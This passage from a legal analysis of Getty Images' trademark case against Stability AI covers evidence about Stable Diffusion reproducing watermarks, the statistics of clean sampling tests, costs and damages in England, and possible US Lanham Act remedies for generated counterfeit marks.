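Only 17 of the 95 pictures came from prompts with the words "news photo" or "vector art". The judge accepted those prompts as realistic and set the others aside as contrived. One prompt copied a caption of more than 60 words about President Obama reviewing troops with the French president. Some of the solicitors' own prompts imitated Getty's house style, such as one about an invented footballer, "Fred Smith of Brittingham Hotspur", which gave the date and place of the match. Emma Varty, the solicitor who typed the prompts, agreed that she was interested only in getting watermarks, even if the pictures were ugly or absurd.

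Copying a caption into a prompt makes a watermark more likely because the model may have learned that caption together with a watermarked photograph. Both sides' experts agreed that the results from Getty's prompts probably overstated how common watermarks were. Professor Brox, Stability's expert, accepted the experiments as "a proof of existence", meaning they showed that the model could produce a watermark but not how likely it was to do so.

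Getty argued that real users also paste in captions, hoping to get a similar picture without paying for a licence. It examined 470,000 prompts that customers typed into its own AI generator and found 690, or about 15 in every 10,000, in which at least five words matched one of its captions. Stability produced a sample of 10,000 prompts from its own users, which contained one match, "a flower in the middle of the desert", a phrase anyone might write without having seen Getty's website. Getty's head of AI accepted under cross-examination that Stable Diffusion's users behaved differently.

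The difference is unsurprising, because people who subscribe to Getty's generator are more likely to have Getty's captions in front of them. But Stability's sample came from people using SDXL and version 1.6 in March and April 2025, so it is weaker evidence of what people typed into version 1 in 2022, when the service was new and users were still learning to write prompts.

The evidence that prompts containing "news photo" would produce Getty watermarks for real users was thin but sufficient. An ordinary user had typed "Old donald trump behind bars in a jail, news photo" into version 1.5, which was not part of the case, and got a Getty watermark. The judge thought other people who wanted a realistic picture would also use "news photo", and that at least one of them in the UK would have got a watermark from each of several versions that were part of the case.

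She drew no such inference for SDXL or version 1.6. The four watermarks that Getty's team obtained from them in separate experiments came from contrived prompts. Getty's staff and lawyers also searched Reddit, Twitter and Discord and found no complaints about these versions. Getty said this meant little, because people throw watermarked pictures away. The judge agreed that they do, but users had still complained on Reddit about the earlier versions.

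### What a clean test can rule out

Stability also tested 1,000 random prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of pictures and prompts from users of version 1, and requested 4,000 pictures from each of versions 1.4, 2.1, SDXL and 1.6. None had a watermark. Stability then tried 525 of the caption-like prompts from Getty's generator, making about 2,100 pictures with each model. The only possible watermarks were two very distorted ones on a single picture.

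A clean test sounds reassuring, but it can rule out only fairly high rates. Suppose that a proportion $p$ of a model's pictures have a watermark and that a tester makes $n$ pictures independently. The chance that all of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a sample of 1,000 pictures contains no watermarks, the upper limit on the true rate is about 0.3%. The true rate could be zero, but at 0.3%, a million pictures would include about 3,000 with watermarks. Getty estimated that DreamStudio's users had made 170 million pictures by October 2022, and about 510,000 of those would have watermarks at the same rate.

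Stability's 4,000 pictures were not all independent, because they came from only 1,000 prompts, and a prompt that produces one watermark is likely to produce another. If they had all been independent, they would have lowered the limit to 0.075%, or 750 in a million. Professor Brox agreed that a million samples would have been better.

The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones. Suppose one real prompt in 2,000 includes "vector art" and half of the resulting pictures have a watermark. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would have about a 61% chance of containing no prompt with that phrase. A biased sample could be worse, and both experts thought DiffusionDB might over-represent artists. In July 2022 a Stability employee noticed a watermark "maybe once every 20-25 instances" in architectural pictures, a problem that a test with few architectural prompts could easily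 miss.

Stability's tests of version 1.4 produced no watermarks, although Stability had conceded that version 1 produced them for real users. A test that finds no watermarks therefore proves little. The judge found the experiments of "extremely limited value" for estimating probabilities. Her conclusion about SDXL is better supported by the absence of complaints and Getty's failed attempts to produce watermarks.

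The same arithmetic applies to the 10,000 prompts that Stability collected from its users. None matched ten or more words of a Getty caption, which is consistent with a rate of up to three in 10,000, or 300 in a million. It is therefore quite possible that somebody pasted in a whole caption, but Getty had the burden of proving that somebody did.

### The stored pictures that nobody examined

Stability had kept more than 243 million pictures that people had made on DreamStudio, which would have been much better evidence. In June 2024 its solicitors told Getty's that copying them all would take 472 hours and that storing them would be "incredibly expensive", and Getty decided not to ask for them.

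Getty later suggested that it would have approached disclosure differently if Stability had openly claimed that no UK user had seen a watermark. The judge rejected this argument because Getty always had to prove its own case and could have analysed the images or taken a sample.

A sample would have taken far less work. At the speed Stability's solicitors described, 100,000 pictures would take about 12 minutes to copy, although choosing them at random and sorting them by version and country would add work. If none had a watermark, the highest plausible rate would fall to about three in 100,000. If some did, the parties could have counted how many were legible and argued about real examples instead of ones a solicitor had made.

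An owner who sues a host should therefore ask early for a random sample of prompts and pictures. The request could raise privacy problems, and a host that deletes its users' pictures may have none to give. If users downloaded the model and ran it themselves, the developer never had the pictures.

### Why three examples did not cover the rest

The judge found infringement from three pictures and would not extend that finding to every watermark generated by the same model versions, because no two watermarks were alike. She called the number of similar, infringing watermarks in the UK "unknowable" because Getty had not tried to estimate it.

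Getty also wanted a finding on how many of its pictures Stability had used for training, partly because a model is more likely to reproduce a watermark that appears often in its training data. Stability admitted that the English-language part of LAION-5B listed about 12.3 million of Getty's pictures and other visual works, but the judge made no finding on how many were used. Filters might have removed many of them before training, and nobody had measured how the number of watermarked training pictures affected the number of watermarked outputs.

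Getty's claim for additional damages rested partly on an accusation of infringement "on a blatant and widespread scale". The judge rejected the claim because she could not say that the trademark infringement was widespread, or that it had continued after version 2.

### The English orders

Stability gave the court an undertaking, a binding promise, that it would no longer host or distribute model versions 1 and 2 or make them available on any platform. Getty also wanted a penal notice, a warning on the order that disobedience can lead to punishment for contempt of court. The High Court of Justice refused, calling the notice "unnecessarily inflammatory". Stability knew what it had promised, it had already retired the models, and Getty had not identified any third party who needed the warning.

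The undertaking does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. According to an article in evidence at the trial, users had uploaded as many as tens of thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion, and any of these that still produce watermarks will continue to do so.

The judge refused Stability permission to appeal against her inference that UK users had encountered watermarks, because she had reviewed the evidence in detail and her conclusions were not "rationally insupportable". Appeal courts seldom reopen such findings, so a developer that wants to contest how often a mark appears needs to do so at trial.

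Getty won on trademarks but still owed Stability money for legal costs. In its costs ruling, the High Court of Justice named Stability the overall winner because Getty had abandoned three large claims near the end of the trial and lost another. The court estimated that the trademark claim accounted for 17.5% of the costs. Stability could not recover that share and also had to pay 75% of Getty's costs on the claim. Together, these deductions reduced Stability's award by 30.6%, so the court ordered Getty to pay 69.4% of Stability's costs, including £4,395,656.89 in advance. *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025) reported that each side had spent over £7 million.

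These figures mostly reflect the copyright and database claims. The judge said Getty would have won overall if it had sued only over trademarks, though its costs award would have been reduced for the issues it lost. After the main judgment, Getty Images complained that it had spent millions of pounds pursuing "only one provider". A working illustrator could not spend that much, but could sue in the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court, a specialist court for smaller cases. It caps damages at £500,000 and usually caps the costs the loser must pay for the liability stage at £60,000.

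### How much Stability owes

The High Court also ordered an inquiry into damages, a separate stage to decide what Stability must pay for the trademark infringement. No ruling on the amount appears to have been published by early December 2026. Stability has complained that Getty has not explained how it would calculate its loss.

Lost sales are a weak basis for damages, because a customer who replaced a stock photograph with a generated image presumably chose one without a watermark. Getty could instead claim the fee that the two companies would have agreed for the use of its name. English courts sometimes calculate damages this way even if the owner would never have granted a licence. In *32Red v WHG* (2013), for example, a judge worked out a notional licence fee for an online casino's use of a name too similar to its rival's.

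The hypothetical negotiation is hard to imagine in this case because Stability would have paid to keep Getty's name off its pictures. Getty would argue that its name made the service look licensed. Stability would answer that users disliked the watermarks and that the court had found only three infringing examples. Unless Getty produces better evidence of the scale of infringement, the award may be small compared with the legal costs.

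### Remedies in the United States

An American court can order a defendant to stop infringing. Since 2020, the Lanham Act has required courts to presume that an owner who proves infringement will suffer irreparable harm without such an order, though the defendant can try to rebut this presumption. A judge could require a host to filter its pictures or withdraw a model.

The Act also lets a court order the destruction of infringing labels and the "plates, molds, matrices, and other means of making" them. An owner might argue that a model's weights are a means of making false watermarks. A judge would probably consider it excessive to destroy a model with many lawful uses if a filter could solve the problem.

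The owner can claim its own losses and the defendant's profits from the infringement. In *Romag v. Fossil* (2020), the Supreme Court held that an owner does not have to prove wilful infringement to recover profits, though the defendant's state of mind remains important. An owner claiming dilution must prove wilfulness to get money. If Getty won in California, it would have to prove Stability's sales, and Stability would then try to show that customers paid for the service despite the watermarks.

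The owner of a counterfeited mark can choose statutory damages instead of proving losses or profits. These range from $1,000 to $200,000 for each mark and each type of goods or services, and the maximum rises to $2 million if the use was wilful. The range does not depend on the number of pictures, so an owner would not need to know how many watermarks a model had drawn, although a judge could consider the scale of the use when choosing a figure.

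### Whether a distorted watermark is a counterfeit

The Lanham Act defines a counterfeit as "a spurious mark which is identical with, or substantially indistinguishable from, a registered mark". To get statutory damages, the owner must also be using the mark and have registered it on the main federal register for the goods or services the defendant supplied. An artist whose signature is unregistered cannot get them, even if the forgery is exact.

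A sign can be similar enough to confuse people without being a counterfeit. A badly garbled watermark clearly fails the counterfeit test, and the version 2.1 picture of a Japanese temple garden, with its "imaiges", probably fails too. In 2007 a federal judge in New York held that toothpaste sold as "Colddate" was not a counterfeit of Colgate, despite the similar names. The extra letter in "imaiges" is a smaller change, but the English judge thought an ordinary user might notice it.

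The clean "iStock" watermarks and the "gettyimages" sign with a stray apostrophe, which Getty's solicitors obtained using a copied caption, are much stronger candidates for counterfeits. The definition of a counterfeit does not mention intent, and a false mark can be "spurious" even if nobody meant to make it, though Stability could object that a counterfeit is a deliberate fake. Intent matters more for a separate remedy, under which courts normally triple the profits or losses when a defendant intentionally uses a mark it knows is counterfeit. Stability's attempts to filter out watermarks would help it resist that claim.

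In *Arcona v. Farmacy Beauty* (2020), a dispute between skincare companies over the words "Eye Dew", the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that a counterfeiting claim requires likely confusion, even if the mark is an exact copy. Getty would also have to check what its registrations cover. If one covers only photographs, Stability could argue, as it did successfully in London, that a generated picture is not a photograph.

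Counterfeiting law was written to stop goods such as fake handbags and pills, and a court may hesitate to apply it to a watermark that spoils the product. But the risk to developers is growing as models get better at lettering. A counterfeit mark must be identical to, or substantially indistinguishable from, a registered one. Stable Diffusion's misspelled marks usually failed that test, but a registered logo that a current model draws perfectly on a generated poster would meet it.
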